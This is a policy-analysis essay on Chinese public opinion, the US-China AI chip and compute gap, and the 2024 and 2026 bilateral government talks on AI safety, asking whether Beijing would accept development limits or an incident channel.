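The survey question that comes closest to asking about a slowdown predates R1. In April 2024 Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University whether they would support a worldwide pause of six months or more in developing large AI systems. About 43 percent opposed a pause and 35 percent favored one. In a 2023 American poll, around 60 percent supported a similar pause. Corvino and Li also cite a poll by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research group, in which 27 percent supported a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 and another 6 percent supported one on all large models.

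Chinese models were then well behind, so hopes of imminent victory cannot explain the students' answers. Optimism about AI itself is a better explanation, since 80 percent of the students thought AI would do more good than harm and only 17 percent thought it could threaten humanity's existence. Some may also have feared that a pause would lock China into second place, which is the worry behind the confidence view. Asking the same question now would help separate these motives. If the students feared lock-in, support for a pause should have grown as the gap narrowed, whereas the expectations view implies that it should have shrunk.

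The same students were much more favorable to cooperation. Sixty-one percent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. But cooperation and regulation were both official policy, and the students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, so some may have given the answer they thought was politically safe.

In December 2025, after R1's release, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China, to choose between pairs of imaginary plans for regulating AI. Each plan put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either government or companies, and operated either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices. Across all seven countries, respondents preferred safety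 to innovation by 12 percentage points. In China the preference for safety was not statistically significant, and respondents preferred national to international regulation. That suggests some reluctance to accept outside limits, but the plans covered AI in workplaces, policing and war, and none involved a deal with Washington.

In the 2025 CISS survey, about 30 percent of respondents rated uncontrolled general AI or superintelligence as a high or very high threat to China, while 60 percent gave that rating to strategic competition with the United States. A leader who defended a slowdown only as protection against runaway AI would appeal to a fear that most Chinese people do not feel strongly.

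Public support is clearer for a principle Xi has already accepted. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Chinese respondents gave an average score of 5.49 out of 7 to the statement that machines must never decide life or death without human control. Yet they also gave a defensive system that destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention 4.98 out of 7 for appropriateness, which suggests that people can support the general principle and still accept a weapon that would violate it.

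### Experiments on backing down

Leaders who fail to carry out a public threat or promise lose approval, a loss that political scientists call an audience cost. Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, but they rely on nationalism for some of their legitimacy and have reason to fear protests.

*Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2017) studied how leaders might limit public disapproval when they back down. In a 2015 experiment, the researchers measured Chinese respondents' approval of a leader who made concessions in a hypothetical conflict with Japan, then tested how five ways of backing down changed it. Approval rose above this baseline when the leader used economic sanctions instead of force, said that China is a peaceful nation, pointed out that a conflict would harm China's development, or accepted mediation by the United Nations. It fell below the baseline when the leader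 backed down in the face of American military threats, especially among nationalists and hawks.

For AI, the results suggest that Beijing could probably defend a limit more easily if it presents it as a Chinese contribution to world peace, a way to prevent an economically damaging accident, or a response to a UN proposal. They also suggest a problem with Goldstein and Salib's plan to threaten trade restrictions if China refuses a deal on the pace of AI. A public threat would give China more material reason to agree but make agreement harder to defend at home. However, Quek and Johnston tested military threats, and an economic threat might provoke less anger. Their comparison also shows only which concessions are less unpopular than others, not whether a leader would do better to make none.

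Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, tested how a government's statements affect public approval when it backs down. One experiment used a hypothetical crisis, and the other selectively reminded people of recent events in China's territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of vague threats that it never carried out. Approval also rose when the government justified current restraint by promising future success, or recalled China's past mistreatment by foreign powers.

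Beijing has rarely made explicit promises about AI that would be damaging to break. Its usual language about technology, like Wang's remark about blockades, is closer to bluster, and it could denounce American containment and still sign an agreement days later. The 2030 goal is the main exception, but it is worded vaguely enough to allow a limit. An official could defend a slowdown by saying that patience now would put China in a stronger position later. That argument would suit a temporary measure, but it would also keep hopes of victory alive and make a permanent limit harder to defend.

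In *How Information Bubble Drives the Chinese Public's Views of China's Global Standing*, the political scientist Haifeng Huang examined whether accurate information can lower inflated expectations. In a 2020 pilot, 2,330 Chinese respondents guessed the results of six measures of China's image, mostly opinion polls in other places. For instance, the median guess was that 57 percent of Hong Kong residents viewed the mainland government favorably, but the true figure was 23 percent. Almost 98 percent of respondents overestimated China's reputation more often than they underestimated it.

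In the main experiment in 2021, which began with 2,545 people, Huang told some of them the real figures. Their factual beliefs moved by more than 20 percentage points. Their views of China, its political system and its future success in the world became less favorable by five or six points, and most of the effect remained two to four weeks later. Expectations can therefore change, and honest reporting about the gap in AI might make a limit more acceptable. But such reporting would also slightly lower the public's opinion of the political system, which gives the government a reason to avoid it.

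Huang studied China's reputation abroad, which the Chinese public can misjudge without misjudging the country's technology. In AI, the public may be right about the reputation, since Public First found that many foreigners think China leads. Chinese media could truthfully report this admiration, and the belief that China leads would be hard to correct even if the best models were still American.

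### A deal between equals

Respondents to the Carter Center's survey seemed open to a trade deal but unwilling to give in to Washington. While 57 percent expected a balanced agreement, 62 percent wanted Beijing to retaliate if Washington began another trade war, even if that harmed China's economy. Asked for the best response to American chip restrictions, 40 percent chose limits on rare earth exports and only 4 percent chose negotiation. Respondents were choosing between four options, so the other 96 percent did not necessarily oppose talks. Still, a leader who answered new export controls by offering safety concessions would be taking an approach that very few respondents considered best.

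None of the experiments tested the claim that calling an agreement equal makes it more popular. Researchers could test this by describing the same limit on training runs to one group as a Chinese proposal, to another as a joint agreement between equals, and to a third as an American demand that Beijing had accepted. If approval barely differed, the political argument for the confidence view would be much weaker. If it differed greatly, diplomats could make a concession politically easier by presenting it differently, without waiting for Chinese models to improve. That would support the rival explanation that Beijing's answer depends on what is asked and who asks.

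Relative strength would still matter, because a claim of equality has to be believable. An incident channel is easy to present as equal, since each government promises to warn the other. Inspections would look equal only if Chinese inspectors could also enter American data centers. A development limit is harder to present as equal. A freeze at each country's present level would visibly preserve an American lead. But a common ceiling below the largest American training runs would restrict the United States first, and Beijing could present it as a Chinese success.

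Beijing could present such a deal as part of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. Asking the public to sympathize with American fears of Chinese AI would be riskier. The University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* summarizes parallel experiments in China and the United States in which asking people to take the other side's perspective could backfire when they felt their identity or goals were threatened.

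### Territory, technology and censorship

Islands and military standoffs are poor models for an AI agreement. Most Chinese people understand what losing an island means, and schools and media have taught them to care about it, but few would know whether a limit on computing power was generous or harsh. The audience costs in these experiments are therefore probably higher than those of a technical agreement, at least if few people hear about the agreement.

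The state also has much more control over what the public learns about such an agreement. An experiment within the 2025 CISS survey shows that news coverage can change opinions quickly. Respondents who read no news beforehand gave the United States 41 points out of 100, compared with 48 for those who read positive reports, 50 for those who read neutral ones, and 35 for those who read negative ones. If Beijing decided to sign, it could order friendly coverage and remove hostile posts. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes that Beijing has extensive means of controlling opinion, yet often tells foreigners that popular nationalism limits its room to compromise. That claim is probably partly a bargaining tactic.

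The objection weakens the expectations view considerably, but censorship has limits. *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation on Chinese nationalism, argues that the state's influence over opinion should not be exaggerated, because citizens make their own calculations about a conflict. Public anger can also stop a fairly technical policy, as it did in 2020, when the government shelved draft rules on permanent residence for foreigners after an online backlash. Washington would probably announce any AI agreement itself, and an American president might describe it as a victory over China. Beijing could censor that statement but would have trouble hiding any visits by American inspectors to Chinese data centers.

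Officials and company executives would know the terms regardless of what newspapers printed. Kenton Thibaut, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told Nover that DeepSeek had convinced policymakers to push hard for technological progress. In the seven countries they studied, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, good educations and senior jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than everyone else. If the same is true in China, resistance to a limit could come mainly from people who would know its terms despite censorship.

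## Chinese-made AI chips and the remaining gap

China's best models are only months behind America's, but its chip industry produces a small fraction of the computing power that America's does. The officials and executives who would judge the terms of an AI agreement know this. Even so, Beijing has kept Chinese companies from getting most of the advanced Nvidia chips that Washington now allows them to buy. Beijing can therefore discuss AI safety more easily without asking for chips, and Washington will find it harder to win major concessions by offering them.

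### How close the models are

A widely quoted figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's AI institute. It put the best Chinese model 2.7 percent behind the best American one in March 2026. The underlying scores come from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Under the standard chess formula, a model that leads by d points should win this share of the votes:

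1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The last column below applies the formula to Stanford HAI's figures:

| | Top American model | Top Chinese model | Gap in points | Gap in percent | Expected American share of votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| February 2025 | 1,405 (OpenAI's o1) | 1,400 (DeepSeek's R1) | 5 | 0.4 | 50.7% |
| March 2026 | 1,503 (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) | 1,464 (ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview) | 39 | 2.7 | 55.6% |

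A voter comparing the two best models of March 2026 would have preferred the Chinese one about 44 percent of the time. The 2.7 percent gap between their ratings is much less informative, because the rating scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing the expected votes. Stanford HAI concludes that the gap has effectively closed, although in March 2026 it was almost eight times as large in points as it had been thirteen months earlier.

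The gap can also be measured in months, as the time since the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. The top American rating rose by 98 points between the two dates in the table, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, a 39-point lead was equivalent to about five months. Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, put the gap at eight months in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026. He also writes that the capability of AI models doubles every four months. If that is right, eight months amounts to two doublings, and the best American models are four times as capable as the best Chinese ones on whatever measure is doubling. A difference that seems trivial to Arena's voters could therefore matter a great deal to someone defending a network against hackers.

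Ordinary tests can also hide a gap. When two models score near the maximum, a test can no longer show which is better, and Stanford HAI finds that models now reach such scores within months on tests meant to stay hard for years. Companies can tune a model to a particular test, and Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a high Arena ranking partly reflects adaptation to Arena.

China and the United States have both released stronger models since March. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes a JPMorgan analysis of open models that Moonshot and Z.ai released over the summer. The bank's analysts thought these models were close to the American frontier and much cheaper to run, but they thought the United States still led in capability.

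### The gap in computing power

China is much further behind in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI used satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI data centers, which Huawei is building in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity for such sites but too few good chips.

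Huawei designs the Ascend series, China's main alternative to Nvidia's accelerators. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is less powerful. McGuire puts China's 2026 production of AI computing power at about 2 percent of American companies' production. Both estimates cover only production, and Chinese companies also buy, rent and smuggle American chips, so the gap in the computing power they use is smaller.

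Memory is the main bottleneck for now. An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of very fast memory chips beside the processor, and Chinese factories make little of it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But over the same two years, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei plans to compensate for its older manufacturing processes by stacking circuits vertically, but the first Ascend chip built that way will not arrive until 2030.

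China can build models nearly as good as American ones with far less computing power, partly because training a single model takes much less computing power than running an AI industry. Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) note in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* that DeepSeek reported using about 2,000 chips, while Meta had used more than 16,000 for its latest system. A follower can also copy methods that the leader had to discover, and McGuire accuses Chinese companies of training models on the outputs of American ones. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that a country with more chips can use AI across more of its economy, even if its rival's best model is equally good.

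Computing power may still affect the gap between American and Chinese models after a delay. DeepSeek bought most of R1's chips while Washington still allowed their sale, and American companies had only begun to install the next generation. Sheehan and Winter-Levy therefore warned in January 2025 that the gap could reopen. Its rise from 5 to 39 Arena points fits that warning, although a single new model can move it by that much.

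### How Chinese developers rate their chances

If Beijing's behavior depends on how strong it thinks it is, Chinese developers' opinions may matter more than any American estimate. In January 2026, eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) described Chinese technology leaders trying to temper expectations. At a Beijing conference that month, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated at most a 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, told the same audience that the gap might actually be widening.

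DeepSeek's Liang had already acknowledged the chip shortage. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a later, leaked transcript of detailed remarks attributed to Liang about Huawei's systems and DeepSeek's computing resources. It also considers a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If the claim is true, Chinese chips can already handle very large training runs, though a large model is not necessarily a frontier one.

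State media describe China's position more favorably. Qi's article uses Stanford HAI's 2.7 percent figure as evidence that Americans have reason to worry about China catching up. Both accounts may be slanted, since developers who want permission to import Nvidia chips have a motive to emphasize shortages, and newspapers that want to show American sanctions failing have one to emphasize parity. Chinese leaders hear both, and could reasonably conclude that China is close enough to negotiate as an equal but not close enough to expect victory soon. That combination favors concessions more than either the confidence view or the expectations view would suggest by itself.

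### The H20: asking for a chip, then discouraging it

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, keeping its computing power below the limit in American export rules. Washington blocked its sale in April 2025 but reversed the decision in July. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales so that China would restart shipments of vital supply-chain materials. By that account, Beijing had used its own export restrictions to force a change in American ones.

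Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. At the end of July, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security weaknesses in the chip, including possible ways to disable it remotely. Nvidia denied they existed. In August, officials urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work.

Chinese chips were not yet good enough to make the H20 irrelevant. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek still served most of its users on Western hardware and that an attempt to train its next model on Huawei chips had caused delays. But Chinese companies had just learned from the April ban how suddenly they could lose an American supplier. Beijing may have wanted Washington to lift the ban without wanting its companies to rely on the H20, since they could then buy the chip in an emergency even if they normally didn't.

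### The H200: permission without purchases

The H200 was a better offer because Chinese chips do not yet match it for training, though it is not Nvidia's newest accelerator. Trump agreed to allow sales in December 2025, and the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case in January 2026. Its conditions included safeguards to stop military users and blacklisted organizations from using the chips remotely, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). By May, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

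In July, Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that more buyers had American licenses for Nvidia's H200 chips but that deliveries were still negligible. That month, Chinese officials told leading AI companies that they could buy limited numbers. Each company had to say how many chips it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Officials wanted companies to use the H200 for training and to prefer Chinese processors for inference (running a finished model).

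ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips by mid-August, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Their American licenses reportedly covered up to 100,000 each, but James (2026) adds in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China.

By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The number comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. On November 17 the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, reported that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the previous quarter. At an assumed price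 of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. The stockpile may be smaller than reported, or Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales at another time.

Kress also said that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. A day earlier, Washington had tightened another part of the controls. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes a rule that makes overseas data centers identify their end users if they serve companies in China and several other countries, and adds licensing requirements for chip sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore. The rule could hurt Chinese companies that rent American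 chips abroad, a practice Beijing's import limits have made more attractive.

### Whether China can do without American chips

Prices in China show that Chinese chips have not made American ones unnecessary, even though Beijing has refused to approve large imports. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington still bans, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered over 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia product that the export rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

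Huawei cannot fill the gap. In September 2026 it shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeded its supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). It compensates for weaker chips by linking up to 15,488 of them in one cluster with optical connections. This works, but it requires more chips, which Huawei is already struggling to make in sufficient numbers.

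Chinese chips can still take over some of the work. Inference, which means running a trained model for users, is easier to move to new chips than training, where thousands of processors must work together for weeks and a fault in one can interrupt the rest. This helps explain why Chinese officials requested in July that Nvidia chips be used for training and Chinese chips for inference.

So Beijing is giving up substantial computing power for independence from foreign chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. By that estimate, the chips reportedly sitting in Hong Kong equal a fifth of several years' domestic production. Beijing would be unlikely to leave them in a warehouse if it thought the AI race would be decided soon and that it was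 about to win. It seems to expect a long competition in which a strong chip industry matters more than a few months' progress on models.

Other explanations are less strategic. Officials may want to guarantee a market for Huawei and its Chinese competitors, or may sincerely fear hidden weaknesses in American hardware. They may also be holding out for Blackwell chips, in which case American chips are still useful as a bargaining tool and Beijing is negotiating over which ones it gets.

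### Two effects on safety talks

A government that can do without American chips has less reason to make safety talks depend on them. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese side complained about export controls. At the Beijing summit two years later, chip controls did not come up. The change helps people such as Sheehan and Singer, who want to keep safety talks separate from chip controls, and it fits the confidence view. But Washington had licensed the H200 by then, so Beijing may have dropped the subject because it had won most of what it could expect.

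The same change leaves Washington with less to trade. It cannot gain much by offering H200s that Beijing will not let into the country. Blackwell chips, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools would be more valuable offers, but supplying any of them would narrow the gap that export controls exist to preserve. Washington also has not tested what safety concessions Beijing would make in exchange for chips, because it used the H20 to obtain supply-chain materials and the H200 to raise revenue. Beijing's lukewarm response to those offers is therefore little evidence of how it would have responded to a serious proposal on testing or inspections.

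American threats have lost less force than American offers. American officials can still target rented computing power, smuggling and imported chipmaking equipment. Chinese companies depend on all three far more than Beijing's official attitude to the H200 implies. But American officials enforce their existing rules imperfectly. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has been on an American blacklist since 2001, bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier. A threat to close such gaps is believable only if Washington can carry it out.

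How much leverage Washington needs depends on the concession. It may need none to get an incident channel, because both governments benefit and neither gives up any computing power. Inspections are harder to get because a count of accelerators in Chinese data centers would reveal the shortage that near-equal model scores hide. Beijing might therefore feel confident enough to sign a joint statement on AI and still refuse to let anyone count its chips. The spread of Huawei's Ascend chips also makes counting harder, because Washington can use Nvidia's sales records to partially count the American chips in China but has no such records for Huawei's.

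The effect of a limit on AI development depends on what it covers. A freeze on model capability would leave China a few months behind. A freeze on data center size would lock in a much more serious disadvantage, since Colossus 2 is roughly 14 times the size of Horinger. A common ceiling on training runs would instead reduce the American advantage. If no run could use more than a tenth of Colossus 2's present capacity, SpaceX could use only a tenth of its site for one run, while Huawei could use all of Horinger.

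### McGuire's case for maximum pressure

McGuire thinks China's progress is the main obstacle to a serious agreement. In this account, Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists using AI, and it treats safety talks as a way to get American technology. As long as Beijing believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating, it will not accept meaningful limits or keep to them.

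McGuire sees three ways to change this. Washington could loosen export controls, let China catch up and hope that it behaves well. It could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperating. Or it could tighten the controls until the American lead grows from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. McGuire prefers the third, along with talks limited to safety that leave out export controls. McGuire argues that if China were far behind and saw American AI as a grave threat, it would want even an agreement that restrained American systems only modestly. China would also be more likely to comply, because superior American models could help detect violations.

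This is the opposite of the confidence view, and the test ban the Soviet Union signed after the Cuban missile crisis gives it some support. But Moscow refused inspectors at the time and then built enough missiles to catch up. If China followed that example, pressure would produce a modest agreement and a larger Chinese chip program, a bad outcome for anyone who wants verified limits.

The plan also relies on a large American lead that may be hard to create. Sheehan and Winter-Levy think export controls probably contributed to DeepSeek's efficiency by forcing its engineers to economize, and they doubt either country can keep a monopoly on very powerful AI for long. Tighter controls would probably slow China, especially in training and widespread use, but they might not triple the gap between the best models. Even if they did, Washington would have to accept restraints on the systems that gave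 it the advantage, and McGuire does not explain why an American government with a two-year lead would want to.

### Suspicion that safety is a pretext

Critics of this approach can answer that pressure would confirm many Chinese observers' suspicion that American talk of AI safety is a pretext for holding China back. Qi's article illustrates this suspicion. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026, he also urged stronger chip controls on China. Li Yong, a trade researcher quoted in the article, dismissed the warnings about runaway AI as a cover for corporate interests. Qi quotes only critics of the American position, so the article is better evidence of the official line than of the range of Chinese opinion.

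McGuire's plan would be unusually easy to attack in this way, since it openly proposes to widen the gap first and negotiate afterward. Excluding export controls from the talks would not help much, because Chinese negotiators would still be discussing safety with a government that was trying to deprive China of computing power. Like Goldstein and Salib's threat of trade restrictions, the plan would make any concession harder for Beijing to defend at home.

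McGuire could fairly respond that Beijing's suspicion is much older than the chip controls. Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a form of struggle, and some blame Soviet concessions for helping cause the Soviet Union's decline. If Beijing will distrust Washington whatever Washington does, Washington loses little by confirming that distrust. This argument is strongest for limits on development, which Beijing has many reasons to refuse, and weaker for incident channels and shared testing, where Beijing would give up little strategically and might agree if it were slightly less suspicious.

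American pressure has not stopped Beijing from agreeing to the least demanding forms of cooperation. Beijing signed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023, about two weeks after Washington announced that it would significantly tighten its chip controls. In November 2026, Xi agreed to the dialogue on nuclear risks three days after Washington issued its rule on remote access. Neither agreement required China to slow its AI development or admit inspectors, so Beijing could accept both without deciding whether American concern about safety was sincere.

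## Government talks on AI in 2024 and 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Chinese leaders still thought their country was well behind. They next held formal talks in September 2026, when the best Chinese models trailed by months. The 2024 contacts led to a joint statement on nuclear weapons, and the 2026 contacts led to an agreement to set up an incident channel. Beijing went one level further in 2026, as the confidence view predicts. But by then Washington was also much keener to talk, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed both governments, and both had a trade truce to protect.

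### The Geneva meeting

Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks in November 2023 at a summit in Woodside, California. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times article, Xi and Foreign Minister Wang Yi already seemed convinced that the two governments needed an emergency channel for AI. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that both men believed in some form of cooperation but felt much less urgency than the Americans.

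Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists six bodies in the Chinese delegation, including the Foreign Ministry, the Cyberspace Administration and the science ministry. But the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania was in charge, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, and Beijing seemed to treat the meeting as part of a wider effort to steady relations. Singer thinks the two sides came to discuss different things, with the Americans bringing technical experts to talk about extreme risks and the Chinese bringing foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted.

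Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to American controls on advanced chips. The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) reports that Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted them. According to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, both governments called the talks constructive in their official summaries, though Washington raised China's misuse of AI and Beijing protested against American restrictions.

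The Economist's account may overstate the Chinese side's refusal to discuss safety. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the meeting produced no significant results but that the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. They could hardly have done so if the Chinese side had refused to discuss safety at all.

Sullivan's explanation for the Chinese attitude is close to the confidence view. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. But a country short of chips has good reason to ask for them whether or not it feels inferior. The newspaper also describes a pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and gets easier terms as a result, as some in Washington think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. Using weakness as an argument in this way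 fits poorly with the idea that Beijing cannot bear to look weak.

### The statement on nuclear weapons

Six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point.

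The sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing to it distanced Beijing somewhat from Moscow, a small but real diplomatic sacrifice.

The restriction was light. In *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024), Paul Scharre, a specialist in military AI, had called human control of nuclear weapons a low bar and noted that the United States had pledged it in 2022 but China's military had not. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two leaders did not really exchange anything, because neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. In their view, the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The statement also allows AI elsewhere in a nuclear command system, such as in analyzing warnings of an attack, as long as a person decides whether to launch.

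Beijing agreed to this while it was behind and without getting the chip controls lifted, so whatever its delegation demanded in Geneva, it did not insist on that for every kind of agreement. Like the Soviet Union in 1963, Beijing was in the weaker position when it accepted a measure that needed no inspectors.

### Two years without formal talks

In August 2024 Wang and Sullivan met in Beijing, and the Chinese summary indicated that there would be a second round of AI talks after the one in Geneva, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The second round did not happen before Biden left office.

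Washington bears much of the responsibility for the lapse in formal talks that followed. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found they "didn't seem particularly interested." Trump and Xi said in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 that they would work together on AI, but formal talks did not resume. Some Chinese specialists were ready to talk sooner. In January 2026 Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for reviving the official dialogue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In February Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference.

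The gap between the two rounds is poor evidence of Chinese resistance, because for most of that time Beijing had no American invitation to turn down.

### The May summit in Beijing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. Less than three weeks later, a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. Just before the visit, a senior US official told reporters that the two countries should set up a channel to communicate about AI.

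On May 19, 2026, four days after Trump left the summit, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Guo gave no agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. He said talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

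Trump and Bessent made it harder for Beijing to present the planned dialogue as a meeting of equals. Trump told Fox News that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and that Xi had been surprised by how well the Americans had done. Bessent said China was substantially behind. If Beijing was unwilling to negotiate while looking weaker, these interviews gave it a good reason to drop the plan. It confirmed the dialogue anyway, though an agreement only to talk needed little justification at home.

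### What Chinese experts asked for

Around the time of the summit, several Chinese specialists published their own terms for cooperation. They advise the government but do not speak for it, and they take part in unofficial talks with Americans.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set the most detailed conditions. In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai (2026) supports exchanges on incident reporting, red teaming and model evaluation methods, provided they are reciprocal. Cai writes that China would not accept risk assessments or compliance rules defined by Washington alone, and that safety evaluation must not become a pretext for intrusive audits of model weights or training data. Cai wants cooperation confined to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so that security does not become a reason to restrict ordinary AI products. Cai also wants developing countries to have a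 say in the rules.

Cai acknowledges that the United States leads in frontier models, advanced chips and evaluation systems, and worries mainly that Washington is using this lead to gain power over the rules. Better Chinese models would only partly reduce that worry, because American companies and institutions could still set the standard tests.

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls sweeping frameworks unrealistic and suggests starting with technical exchanges on safety evaluation, exercises that simulate AI failures, and ways to communicate about incidents whose cause is uncertain. Xiao is concerned that a malfunction could look like an attack. Xiao also thinks talk of a race makes cooperation harder, because any cooperation then looks like conceding an advantage. The confidence view centers on the same political drawback, but Xiao attributes it to how both countries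 describe the competition, which a narrower gap would not necessarily change.

Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao saw more room for cooperation outside the military. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) advises against rushing into substantive military talks and focuses mostly on civilian matters, such as loss of control over AI, unemployment and disaster forecasting. On military matters, Sun suggests that the two countries could build on the 2024 statement by extending it to other nuclear powers and other strategic weapons. They could also make it more precise by agreeing on red lines for AI at each step of a nuclear decision. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and expects little openness about such systems soon.

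The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, made the broadest case for cooperation. In its essay, it described AI as an area where China and the United States need "constructive strategic stability," a phrase Xi also used at the summit. It cited Mythos as a sign of how fast capabilities are advancing, and warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Its call for cooperation rests on a confident view of China's position, since it argued that only these two countries have the resources to lead an effective international response.

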